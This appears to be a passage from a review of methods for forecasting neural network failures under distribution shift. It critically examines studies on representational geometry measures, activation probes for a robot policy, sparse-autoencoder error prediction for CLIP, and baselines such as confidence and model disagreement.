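Forecasts of failure are most useful when engineers have no data from the new conditions. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for quantities computed from in-distribution images that predict out-of-distribution performance. They compared these with cholesterol, which doctors used to predict heart disease before they understood the mechanism.

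They used the activations of the layer just before the classifier. Each image is a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and the images of one class form a cloud of points. To measure how well the clouds are separated, imagine projecting them at random onto fewer and fewer dimensions. The critical number of neurons, N_crit, is the smallest number of dimensions at which a flat boundary still separates the clouds in at least half of the random projections. The theory that Chou and colleagues use gives

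```
N_crit = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))
```

where P is the number of clouds and the other three quantities describe their shape:

- The effective dimension D is roughly the number of directions in which the images of a class vary.
- The effective radius R is the spread of a cloud relative to the distance of its centre from the origin.
- The effective utility Ψ lies between 0 and 1. It is low when the variation within a class has shrunk without making the classes easier to separate.

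All three give most weight to the points that matter for drawing the boundary. For two clouds with D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N_crit is 20/1.8 = 11.1. If D falls to 7 and R and Ψ stay the same, N_crit falls to 7.8, so lower-dimensional clouds are easier to separate.

Chou and colleagues found that networks with flatter clouds generalised worse to new classes. They trained several kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with many settings of the learning rate and of the penalty on large weights. All the networks fitted more than 99 per cent of the training images and scored 88 to 95 per cent on new images of the same classes. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its activations to recognise classes that the network had never seen. The probes did worse on networks with a lower D and Ψ, and this held across designs and training methods. In-distribution accuracy predicted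 the probes' performance only weakly and inconsistently.

They interpret low values as overspecialisation, in which a network keeps only the few features that its training classes require. This agrees with accounts of shortcut learning, but they did not test whether the measures detect a planted shortcut. The relation holds only among networks that have learned their task about equally well, because untrained networks have a very high D but generalise badly.

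Chou and colleagues tested their measures on 20 ImageNet architectures from a public library, each with two sets of trained weights, the second always more accurate on ImageNet. They predicted that one set would transfer better if both its D and its Ψ were higher by more than the measurement error, and otherwise made no prediction. They then trained linear probes on nine other datasets, including flowers, cars, food, aircraft and skin lesions. Their predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73 per cent), while choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right in 37 per cent.

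The gap is less impressive than it looks. The 126 comparisons cover the 14 architectures for which the published results include a prediction, while the 37 per cent seems to cover all 20. For 13 of the 14, the prediction was that the first set would win. Someone who always chose the first set, without measuring anything, would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67 per cent. The measures were right in seven more, all from a wide ResNet. For the three vision transformers, they were right in only 12 of 27 comparisons. The comparisons are also not independent, since eight of the 14 architectures belong to one family.

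Other measures of the clouds' shape, including simpler ones, were correct in 62 to 76 per cent of comparisons. The study is good evidence that a network with higher ImageNet accuracy can have worse features for other tasks, but weaker evidence that D and Ψ are the right measures for detecting this.

The shifts in these tests were new classes, which is a different problem from driving the same kinds of road in other weather. Chou and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on corruptions such as fog, reduced contrast and noise. In those tests, in-distribution accuracy was the best predictor, though not always, and the relation with the shape of the clouds did not hold. Engineers therefore cannot rely on D and Ψ to predict whether a steering network will cope with fog.

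### Warnings while the system runs

Another approach is to monitor a network's activations for signs of failure while it runs. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested this on OpenVLA, an open robot policy with 7 billion weights that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. OpenVLA attempted five simulated tasks 20 times each. It succeeded in 57 of the 100 attempts with normal images and in 17 when a black rectangle covered part of each image.

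Mahato and Ren recorded the activations of one layer at every step and fitted a linear probe to separate the steps just before a failure from much earlier ones. They evaluated it by AUROC, the probability that a random step from the 15 before a failure scores higher than a random other step. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. In failed attempts with the black rectangle, the probe on layer 16 of 32 had an AUROC of 0.972. Their baseline, the variation in the policy's actions when they slightly disturbed the image, had an AUROC of 0.496.

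The 0.972 is less useful than it seems. The test attempts had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed as the attempts used to fit the probe, so the probe may have recognised familiar situations. An attempt that runs out of time can count as failing at its last step, so a probe that only tracked how far the attempt had gone might also score well. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the same probe scored 0.689. Changing the colours caused no failures, so it could not test the probe.

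False alarms were common too. With a threshold that only 5 per cent of the steps on normal images exceeded, the probe averaged 3.32 separate warnings per attempt on those images. Some of these may have been justified, since the policy often fails on normal images. But a driver who got three warnings on every trip would soon ignore them. Mahato and Ren conclude only that the activations contain information about failure, and do not claim to have a working predictor.

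In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) predict CLIP's errors on individual images and try to make the reasons understandable. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild another network's activations, here CLIP's, from a few active units out of a large set, here 49,152. Ideally, each unit stands for one concept that a person can recognise. They then train a small network on the 300 strongest units to judge whether CLIP's classification is correct.

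The AUROC for telling errors from correct answers was 93.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, 85.6 on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and 81.4 on ImageNet. The best of the four rival methods reached 91.7 on CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues also found that when CLIP made errors, units for specific classes weakened and units for ambiguous concepts or visual style strengthened.

The method must be trained on labelled failures. Ma and colleagues produced these with two kinds of adversarial attack and four corruptions: speckle noise, blur, spatter and changed colour saturation. They built the test set in a similar way, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the method works under a kind of shift it wasn't trained on, such as fog.

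Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that explanations of a network can serve as evaluation only if they make falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims. They point out that the concepts a sparse autoencoder recovers depend on its training data. In one case they cite, a unit that signalled refusal in a language model's chats did not do so on ordinary web text. Similarly, a unit that stands for "road edge" in clear weather might stand for something else in snow.

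### Accuracy, confidence and agreement

A measurement of activations is worth making only if it predicts failure better than simpler measures do. The simplest is in-distribution accuracy, which was the best predictor of performance on the corrupted images of Chou and colleagues but failed to rank the nearly identical networks of D'Amour and colleagues. The results are consistent because the networks in the first study differed by up to 7 points in accuracy, while those in the second scored about the same.

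A classifier's confidence takes no extra computation to obtain. Chou and colleagues included average confidence on in-distribution images among their candidate predictors and found it less consistent than the shape of the activation clouds. Neither FailSAE nor the OpenVLA study compared its method with the network's confidence, so it is unclear how much the activations add. Checking for low confidence can miss failures under a shortcut shift, because a classifier can be wrong with very high confidence, as the one that relied on trees was.

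Agreement between models needs images from the new conditions but no labels. Engineers train two networks and count how often their answers differ. If two networks give different answers for an image, at least one is wrong, so

```
average error of the two networks ≥ half of their disagreement rate
```

If two classifiers disagree about 30 per cent of the bends in a new town, their average error there is at least 15 per cent, because at least one of them is wrong about each of those bends. A high rate of disagreement therefore proves that at least one classifier is often wrong.

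A low disagreement rate doesn't show that two networks are accurate, because networks trained on the same data may share a shortcut. Two of the bend classifiers described earlier, with weights of 1 and 2 on the tree cue, disagree on 1 per cent of bends in the training town. In the town with reversed trees they disagree on 15 per cent, which implies an average error of at least about 8 per cent, but their actual errors are 76 and 91 per cent. The jump from 1 to 15 per cent would still be a useful warning, and none of the studies above tested whether a measurement of activations gives a better one.

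If engineers can get labelled images from the new conditions, they can test the network on them directly, and other forecasts of its accuracy should be compared with that test. With 200 labelled foggy images and a true accuracy of 80 per cent, the estimate is usually within about 6 points. Block-by-block retraining needs such images too, so it cannot forecast accuracy much better than the test, but it is useful for locating the fault. A steering network also needs test drives, because recorded images do not show how its errors build up.
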